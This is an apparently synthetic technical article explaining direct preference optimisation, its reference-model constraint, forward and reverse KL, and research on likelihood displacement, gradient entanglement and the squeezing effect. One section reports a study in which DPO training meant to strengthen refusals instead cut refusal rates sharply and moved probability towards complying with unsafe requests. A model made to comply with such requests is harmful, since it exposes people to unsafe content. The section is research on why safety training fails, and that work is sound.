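# Divergence-constrained and risk-sensitive preference optimisation for language models

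## What the preference loss contains and what the reference model does

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A human annotator, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better one. It normally follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Comparisons are often easier to collect than good examples, but they cover a tiny part of what a model can write, and a model trained on them without constraint can lose fluency or variety. Most methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and limit how far the trained model can move from it.

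A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Divergence-constrained methods differ in which divergence they limit and where in the response they limit it. Risk-sensitive methods replace an average in the training objective with a rule that can give bad outcomes more weight. Both kinds of method build on direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived DPO from an older, more cumbersome procedure.

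In what follows, x is a prompt and y is a response. A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The reference model, π_ref, is frozen and is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which the policy starts. In each pair of responses, y_w is the preferred one and y_l is the dispreferred one. The log-ratio of a response is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero at the start of training, positive when the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does, and negative when the policy makes it less likely.

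### From comparisons to an objective

A comparison records which response won and nothing about by how much. DPO fills the gap with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

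A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same formula results if an annotator perceives each reward with independent Gumbel-distributed random noise and picks the larger total. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

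The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in two steps. It fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, and then trains the policy to maximise

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ), with y drawn from π_θ

The second term is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, which is the log-ratio averaged over the policy's own outputs. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on two grounds: the reward model is accurate only near the responses on which it was trained, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that anchoring the policy to the reference model keeps updates stable. The policy has to sample discrete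 text before the reward model can score it, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply to this objective. Practitioners therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which requires considerable sampling and tuning.

### Deriving the loss

DPO avoids the second step by solving the objective on paper. For a single prompt the objective is the policy's average of r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, of the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β. The reward term fits inside the logarithm, as a factor exp(r(x,y)/β) that multiplies π_ref. To make that product a proper distribution, divide it by its sum over all possible responses,

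Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β )

What remains to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), where

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π_r, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

Suppose only two responses exist. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, Z is 0.8 + 0.2e ≈ 1.344, and the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.595 and 0.405. With β = 0.1, the difference in reward is multiplied by ten in the exponent, and the second response's probability rises to 0.9998.

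For a real model Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, and nobody can compute it. The next step is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.295 and 0.705, and their difference is 1, which is the true difference in reward.

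Putting the policy π_θ in place of the unknown optimum gives the margin and the loss:

u = β log[ π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ]

L_DPO = −log σ(u), averaged over the pairs in the dataset

This is the loss of an ordinary two-way classifier, and β times the log-ratio takes the place of a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this substitution loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function differs from one of this form only by a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

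### The gradient, its weight and the role of β

The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), so the gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β σ(−u) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down, and the factor σ(−u) sets how hard. At the start u is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the policy has the pair the wrong way round, at u = −1, the weight is 0.73; at u = 1 it has fallen to 0.27, and at u = 5 to 0.007. Pairs that the policy already separates well almost stop contributing. (The derivation in the appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* prints the weight with the two responses swapped; the main text has it right.)

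The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the bracket and appear only in u. For a given pair and policy, the reference model therefore affects the strength of the push but not its direction. This is a much smaller role than the word "constraint" suggests, but it still matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a cruder method that raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without weighting the push. Its sample summaries of Reddit posts consisted of a few words followed by "when" repeated dozens of times.

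*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the margin as β times the difference between the policy's log-odds of y_w over y_l and the reference model's. A positive margin therefore means that the odds of y_w over y_l are higher under the policy than under the reference model, though y_w may still be the less likely response. If the reference model made y_l twenty times as likely as y_w, and training has cut this to 2.7 times, the difference in log-odds is about 2. With β = 0.1 the margin is +0.2, and the policy still generates y_l more often.

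β has changed its job along the way. In the RLHF objective it is the price of divergence; in the DPO loss it multiplies the margin. A small β means that the log-ratios must move further apart before the weight fades. To reach u = 1 they must differ by 10 when β is 0.1, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 22,000, and by only 2 when β is 0.5, which multiplies them by 7.4. Those are the two values that Rafailov and colleagues used, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. β also multiplies the gradient itself, so it acts partly as a step size. Models are sensitive to it. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found the best constraint to be much weaker than the one behind the earlier chat models Zephyr and Tulu 2, yet going slightly below the best strength could quickly degrade the model.

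### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages the log-ratio over the policy's responses, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages the negative log-ratio over the reference model's responses. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning image generators, notes that as the policy's probability for a response goes to zero, that response's term goes to zero in the reverse KL but to infinity in the forward KL. The literature calls reverse KL mode-seeking, because it lets the policy concentrate on a few peaks of a distribution, and forward KL mass-covering.

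The two-response example shows how much this matters when the objective also includes a reward. With forward KL in the objective, the optimal policy gives each response the probability β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1 the two penalties give similar results, and the response with reward 0 has a probability of 0.595 under reverse KL and 0.553 under forward KL. At β = 0.1 its probability is 0.0002 under reverse KL, or about once in 5,500 samples, and 0.078 under forward KL, or about once in 13.

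With a small enough β or a large enough gap in reward, the policy still collapses onto the best response under forward KL, as it does under reverse KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that forward KL leaves a probability of at most β(1 − p)/Δ outside the best response, where p is the reference model's probability for that response and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. In the example the bound is 0.08, very close to the true value. As β falls, the probability of the other responses shrinks in proportion to β under forward KL and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL.

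The term "mode-seeking" also needs some care. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the optimum under reverse KL keeps a non-zero probability on every output to which the reference model gives one, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This is mathematically correct, but a non-zero probability can be as small as 0.0002, so an output may still almost never appear. Under the formula for π_r, two responses with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so a good answer that the reference model rarely wrote stays rare beside an equally good one that it wrote often. *SAGE* (2026), which studies reasoning tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, describes a stronger effect, in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely under the reference model. The formula alone does not predict this for equally rewarded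 answers, but imperfect optimisation might produce it. As the derivation showed, maximising the objective is the same as fitting the policy to π_r in reverse KL, and a network that cannot match all the peaks of π_r can do well by matching some of them.

The labels also don't establish which direction of KL better preserves what a model knows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a model that has an old skill and learns a new one. In its illustration, forward KL causes more forgetting, contrary to what the label "mass-covering" suggests. Forward KL spreads the policy over the new target and takes probability away from the old peak, while reverse KL moves a different peak to the target and leaves the old one in place. However, the divergence in this example is measured against the training target, not a reference model, so the result does not carry over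 directly to the penalty in DPO.

### Where the constraint is during training

DPO does not compute a reverse KL at any training step. The published code for the loss takes the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model, along with β. It draws no samples from the policy, which a direct estimate of the reverse KL would need. The forward KL is easier to estimate offline, and *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds it as a penalty because its stored data came from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicitly integrated through the reference model. More precisely, the derivation of the loss uses the constraint, but the loss itself retains only the log-ratios between the policy and the reference model for the two responses in each pair.

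*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that an offline method such as DPO enforces its regularisation only on the responses in the dataset, so the reverse KL of the trained policy can be arbitrarily large where the reference model covers the space of responses poorly. The common claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF assumes that β times the log-ratio matches the true reward for every possible response, up to the usual constant, but training on a finite set of pairs cannot guarantee this.

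The best evidence that the implicit constraint can work well in practice comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who did measure the reverse KL at evaluation. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared 22 runs of several methods at different settings. At every level of KL, DPO reached the highest reward, even when PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had access to the true reward. But the setting was favourable, because the model was small and the reference model had generated all the training responses, four for each of 25,000 short openings.

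### Two policies with the same loss

A single pair is enough to show what the loss leaves open. Take β = 0.1. Under one policy the preferred response has a log-ratio of −2 and the dispreferred one −12, so

u = 0.1 × (−2) − 0.1 × (−12) = 1

The loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313 and the weight is σ(−1) = 0.269. Under a second policy, the log-ratios are +5 and −5, so u = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 again, and the loss and weight are unchanged. But the first policy has made the preferred response 7.4 times less likely than it was under the reference model, and the second has made it 148 times more likely. The loss is the same because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, and both are higher by 7 under the second policy.

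The divergences are no better determined. Suppose the reference model gave each of the two responses a probability of 0.004 and spread the other 0.992 over everything else. The policy's remaining probability can then go to different places:

| Log-ratios of y_w and y_l | Where the remaining probability goes | Loss | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and −5 | other responses, in the reference model's proportions | 0.313 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
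| −2 and −12 | other responses, in the reference model's proportions | 0.313 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| −2 and −12 | one response to which the reference model gave one in a million | 0.313 | 13.8 | infinite |

The policy that did what the annotator wanted has moved much further from the reference model, by either measure, than the harmless policy in the second row. The third policy has lost nearly all the responses the reference model could write. The DPO loss on this pair is the same for all three.

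Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They add that once the gap between the two responses is wide enough, the weight fades whatever the absolute probabilities are, so nothing in the loss raises them again if they have fallen. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, make the same point by noting that a target for the margin gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example β is 1, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, and the target requires the policy to make the preferred response 20 times as likely as the other. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet the target, and both are higher than in the reference. The second solution they print, 0.001 and 0.0002, has a ratio of only 5, but the argument still holds because 0.001 and 0.00005 meet the target and both are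 lower than in the reference.

The problem comes from the sparse data as much as from the formula. Guo and colleagues show that if comparisons covered every possible response, the part of the loss that does not depend on the labels would keep the policy close to the reference model, and would be zero only if the two were identical. With only a handful of labelled responses per prompt, it no longer does this. Whether training then drifts towards the first policy or the second depends on the optimisation. The bad outcome, in which the preferred response loses probability while the loss improves, is called likelihood displacement.

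### Where the loss can be changed

The derivation can be changed in three places. The first is the divergence in the original objective. Wang and colleagues show that for a whole family of divergences, including forward KL, the normalising constant still cancels, and another function of the ratio π_θ/π_ref replaces the logarithm in the margin. This changes how the loss scores the two responses, but it still uses only those two responses.

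A second option is to add terms to the loss. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps u and subtracts from it a quantity built from the sequential KL, which sums the forward KL between the two models' next-token distributions along each response. This term does compute a divergence during training, and it covers the tokens the model might have written at each position as well as those in the data. Other added terms constrain the probability of the preferred response.

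The RLHF objective averages the reward and the log-ratio, and the sequential KL averages over the vocabulary at every position. An average can look acceptable even when a few outcomes are very bad. A risk-sensitive method replaces one of these averages with a risk measure, which can give such outcomes more weight. The method therefore has to specify both which average it replaces and which measure it uses.

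## Why preferred and dispreferred responses drift apart in training

The DPO loss does not determine whether the preferred response gains or loses probability, and in practice its probability often falls. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which partly overlap but disagree about which preference pairs cause the drop.

### What the training curves show

In a typical DPO run, the log-probabilities of both responses fall, but that of the dispreferred response falls faster, so the margin grows. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, plotted these curves for the open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which they trained on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts. Under DPO, both log-probabilities fell, and they moved up and down together from step to step even as the gap between them widened. Another of their runs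 with a margin-based loss made both responses more likely, which is a bad result if the aim was to stop the model from writing the dispreferred one. As the log-ratios move away from zero, the sequential KL along each response also grows.

The log-probability of preferred responses also falls on data outside the training set. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from various language models, rated by GPT-4. The average log-probability of the preferred responses was lower after training.

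In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during training. Since probabilities sum to one, some other responses must become more likely when this happens. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they paraphrase it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A plot of the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities cannot distinguish these cases, because it covers only the responses in the pairs.

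Because DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. Yuan and colleagues point out that when both responses come from a model still in training, it is unclear whether the preferred one should become more likely, so a fall in its probability isn't always unwelcome. Its probability clearly should rise if it is a correct mathematical solution or comes from a stronger model.

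### How one response's gradient moves the other

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x) with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times βσ(−u). For a small step, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

Δ log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ C( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l )

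Δ log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ C( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² )

Subtracting the change in the dispreferred response's log-probability from the change in the preferred response's gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. The gap therefore widens even if both responses lose probability. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling between the two responses' gradients "gradient entanglement".

If ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 4 and g_w·g_l = 1.5, then, in units of C, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and that of the dispreferred response by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Both responses become less likely, but the difference between their log-ratios rises by 2.

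The preferred response's probability falls exactly when g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the gradients must point in similar directions and g_l must be longer than g_w. If g_w is longer, gradients that point in similar directions can make both responses' probabilities rise. Yuan and colleagues often found g_l to be longer, which fits the fall in their DPO curves.

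Yang and colleagues measured the inner product on the UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, and found that it was positive for 71.4% of pairs. A positive inner product is necessary but not sufficient for the probability of the preferred response to fall, because the inner product must also exceed ‖g_w‖². It was below ‖g_l‖² for 81.7% of pairs, and a small DPO step on any of these would lower the probability of the dispreferred response.

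Yuan and colleagues extend the formulas to losses that weight the two gradients differently, with d_w on the preferred response and d_l on the dispreferred one. In the example above, the probability of the preferred response rises if d_w/d_l is above 1.5, and that of the dispreferred response still falls if the ratio is below 2.67. Adding an anchor term on the preferred response raises d_w. Replacing the reverse KL in the derivation with another divergence makes both weights depend on the log-ratios.

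These formulas hold for any network when the update uses a single pair and a small step. They describe the fall in terms of gradients but do not identify which pairs have such gradients. In real training, each step also averages over a batch, so other pairs affect the response's probability too.

### What a fall requires

A very simple model shows what has to be present. Suppose each response is a single token and the model has one free parameter for each token's logit, the score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The difference between the two log-probabilities is then just the difference between the two logits. A DPO step raises the preferred token's logit by some amount δ, lowers the dispreferred token's by δ and leaves the others alone. The preferred token's probability is multiplied by

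e^δ / [ 1 + p_w(e^δ − 1) − p_l(1 − e^(−δ)) ]

where p_w and p_l are the two probabilities before the step. The denominator is always smaller than e^δ, so the preferred token gains probability at any step size. With p_w = 0.6, p_l = 0.1 and δ = 1, it goes from 0.6 to 0.83. For small steps its log-probability rises by δ(1 − p_w + p_l). (Yuan and colleagues print this expression with the signs of the two probabilities swapped, but it is positive either way.)

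The same holds for longer responses if every context has its own free logits, because the two responses then share parameters only up to the token where they diverge. Before that token the two pushes cancel, at that token the result above applies, and after it the preferred response receives only upward pushes. With one pair, the probability of the preferred response can therefore fall only if the model shares parameters across contexts or tokens, as every neural network does.

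Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in one word and then continue identically. They assume that the shared words are more likely after the preferred word, and that a change in the logits at a given position affects both responses. Suppose a shared token has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the dispreferred one, and only one alternative exists. Because the model is less certain of the token in the dispreferred response, training pushes its logit down more than up. In units of the step size, the token's logit falls by 0.3 overall and the alternative's rises by 0.3, which lowers the token's log-probability in the preferred response by 0.06. If the two differing words were equally likely, the preferred word's log-probability rises by 1, so seventeen such shared tokens are enough to make the whole preferred response less likely.

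They tested this by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label Twitter posts as positive or negative. When each response was only "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred response gained probability. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the preferred one lost probability, and it lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The token gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were strongly aligned, in some cases almost perfectly.

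### Similar responses and the geometry of the model

Razin and colleagues found that the probability of a preferred response can fall even when the response is a single token. They used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt is a statement and the model replies with one token to say whether it agrees. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model by DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

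| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; also "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; also "yes" and "Yeah" |
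| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The drop in the preferred token's probability from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama was harmless, because the probability moved to variants that differ only in capitals or a leading space. But when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, probability often moved to a word with the opposite meaning. A preferred token that starts at 0.99 can gain only about 0.01 in log-probability, so any further widening of the gap has to come from lowering the dispreferred token's log-probability.

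The free-logit argument fails here because a language model computes its logits from shared quantities. The network turns the prompt and the preceding tokens into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction, and unembeddings often encode meaning.

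In a simplified example, a single direction runs from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by a multiple of −1 − (−2) = +1, towards the affirmative end. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", and the embedding moves by one unit, the logits change by −1, −2 and +2, and the probabilities become 0.30, 0.006 and 0.70. The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to 46, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

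For longer responses the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues derive how fast the preferred response's log-probability changes, on the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. The result contains inner products between the embeddings of the two responses, with coefficients that they found to be mostly positive in practice. Setting all the coefficients to one gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

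CHES = s_w·s_l − ‖s_w‖²

where s_w and s_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and the dispreferred response. This has the same form as the condition from gradient entanglement, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. If s_w is (2, 1) and s_l is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2, and the preferred response is likely to fall. If s_l is (1, −1), the score is 1 − 5 = −4. Two identical responses score 0, which is right, because their gradients cancel and DPO learns nothing from them. (Yang and colleagues found such a pair in UltraFeedback, where both responses read "Female.") The worst pairs are therefore similar in direction but have a larger sum on the dispreferred side.

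To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by CHES, took subsets of 512 pairs around five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each subset. With UltraFeedback and all three models, a higher score always meant a larger fall in the probability of the preferred responses, and training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Rankings by edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into the other) and by the similarity of the last hidden embeddings did not predict the fall. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

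The CHES score partly reflects length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one. A high CHES score therefore does not necessarily mean that a reader would find the two responses similar.

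### How safety training lost refusals

Displacement did the most harm when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, and sampled two responses from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. They then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs.

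The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. Probability moved away from the preferred refusals, and some went to answers that complied with the request. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the result.

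Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on this small set prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave much the same result, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Less training alone would not explain why refusals increased, although it does give the model less opportunity to go wrong. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Both sets lowered the refusal rate, as the full dataset had, which supports similarity within the pair as the cause.

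### Where the lost probability goes

CHES helps predict how far the preferred response's probability falls, but it does not identify which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues write that their theory makes these hard to describe when responses are long. Ren and Sutherland (2024) address this question in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* through what they call the squeezing effect.

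They consider what happens when training pushes down one token and does nothing else. With free logits, a step of size δ against token l lowers its logit by δ(1 − p_l) and raises the logit of every other token v by δp_v. Likely tokens therefore get a bigger boost. After normalisation the log-probability of v changes by

δ( p_v + p_l − Σp² )

where Σp² is the sum of all the squared probabilities. Token v gains only if its probability is greater than Σp² − p_l. The table shows the resulting changes in probability for a vocabulary of four tokens, per unit of δ.

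| Token | Probability | Change if training pushes down D | Change if training pushes down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.120 | −0.097 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.066 | +0.072 |
| C | 0.09 | −0.039 | +0.023 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.015 | +0.002 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D makes A gain 0.120, but only 0.015 of this comes from D. The rest comes from B and C, which training was not supposed to change. If C were part of the preferred response, it would lose almost half its probability per unit of δ. Pushing down the likely token A raises the probability of all the others. Ren and Sutherland prove for this setting that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. They also describe a general trend in which the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and the suppressed token is unlikely.

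The result does not transfer directly to DPO, which pushes the preferred response up as well as the dispreferred response down. Where both pushes act on the same logits with equal strength, the terms that cause squeezing cancel, and the outcome is harmless, as in the free-logit model. Squeezing occurs only in contexts where the downward push is stronger, for instance after the responses have diverged. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated with both pushes and many tokens.

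Their experiments nevertheless show the pattern they expected. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. For 500 of the prompts they also tracked responses that were not in the training data, such as rephrasings of the two answers. Under DPO all of these responses lost probability. They then added up the log-probability of the likeliest token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the preferred response rose under supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The next-token distributions had therefore become much more peaked, though the likeliest tokens do not necessarily form a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such peaks may explain why some models repeat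 phrases after DPO.

If unlikely dispreferred responses cause the squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both responses in each pair, instead of the preferred one alone, and then ran DPO. Other responses lost probability more slowly than in the ordinary procedure. Before DPO, with ChatGPT as the judge, this model won 47% of comparisons against one trained the ordinary way, because it had learned to imitate bad answers. After four epochs of DPO it won 69%. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% before DPO and 60% after four epochs. By six epochs, its win rate had fallen to 67% with ChatGPT and 54% with Claude.

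*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) builds on the same idea for models that process images and text. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The DPO weight should shrink on such pairs, but often not by enough to suppress the downward push. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains squeezing geometrically. Ordinary training shrinks the error between the model's distribution and its target fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and a downward push makes the error grow fastest in those same directions. Squeezing and likelihood displacement are not always the same phenomenon, as the paper assumes, because one can occur without the other. In the one-dimensional example, "Yes" overtook "No" from a starting probability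 of 0.10, so the probability did not go to the token that was already most likely.

The downward push is also useful. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that lower the probability of some responses with methods that only imitate good ones. The methods with a downward push generally did better, especially when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. Removing the push would prevent squeezing but also slow the transfer of probability to better answers.

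### Whether DPO acts faster on the dispreferred response

In most curves the dispreferred response falls much further than the preferred one moves in either direction. *3D-Properties*, by Yan, Miao and colleagues, lists a drastic drop in the dispreferred response's likelihood among the basic properties of DPO. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, attribute this to the loss function itself. They write x₁ and x₂ for the ratios π_θ/π_ref of the preferred and the dispreferred response and differentiate the loss:

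∂L/∂x₁ = −β x₂^β / [ x₁(x₁^β + x₂^β) ]

∂L/∂x₂ = β x₂^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

In magnitude, the derivative of the loss with respect to x₁, for the preferred response, is x₂/x₁ times the derivative with respect to x₂, for the dispreferred one. This ratio is below 1 once the policy separates the pair correctly, and the authors conclude that DPO lowers the probability of the dispreferred response faster than it raises that of the preferred one. For example, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, the loss is four times as steep in x₂ as in x₁.

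The derivatives are correct, but they differ in size because they are taken with respect to the ratios x₁ and x₂ rather than their logarithms. Multiplying each derivative by its ratio gives the derivative with respect to the log-ratio. The results are −βσ(−u) and +βσ(−u), which are equal in size and opposite in sign. Training changes x₁ and x₂ only indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. If a step raised the preferred response's log-ratio by 0.1 and lowered the other by 0.1, x₁ would rise from 2 to 2.21 and x₂ would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, so x₁ would change more.

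The argument also can't explain displacement, because a step against these derivatives always raises x₁. Feng and colleagues, who report no experiments, suggest informally that the gradients may partly counteract each other when the two responses are similar. This is closer to the cause that Yuan and colleagues later formalised. Larger gradients for the dispreferred response explain the lopsided curves better, because they also explain why the preferred response's probability can fall.

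### When a fall is to be expected

Another argument needs no gradients at all. *MaPPO* (2025) credits it to a later paper by Rafailov and co-workers, and summarises its conclusion as that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred response. The argument starts from the average log-ratio over responses that the reference model itself would write:

E[ log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ) ≤ 0, with y drawn from π_ref

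This is the negative of the forward KL, so any movement away from the reference model lowers the average. In the two-response example from the derivation of DPO, with β = 1, the average is 0.8 × (−0.295) + 0.2 × 0.705 = −0.095 even for the optimal policy.

How much this implies for the preferred responses depends on where they come from. If supervised fine-tuning used the preferred responses, the reference model has learned to write text like them, and their average log-ratio should fall once the policy moves. If instead both responses in each pair are samples from the reference model, the identity covers the two together. Write G for the average gap between their log-ratios. The average log-ratio of the preferred responses is then

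G/2 − KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

For fresh samples, at β = 0.1 and an average margin of 1, G is 10 and the preferred responses fall on average only if the forward KL exceeds 5, so "inevitably" is too strong here. The policy may fit its training pairs more closely. The identity also concerns an average, so individual preferred responses can rise, and it doesn't show whether the responses that gain are good.

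### Experiments that separate the explanations

All of these accounts allow the margin to grow while the probability of the preferred response falls. Gradient entanglement is compatible with each of them because it describes the effect of a gradient step in any network. The accounts differ on which conditions are necessary for this fall and which preference pairs risk causing it.

Razin and colleagues list limited model capacity, multiple training examples, multiple tokens and the initial supervised fine-tuning as earlier explanations for displacement. In their experiments, models trained on a single prompt with one-token responses still lost probability on the preferred token, even without the initial fine-tuning. These factors may make displacement worse, but it can occur without them.

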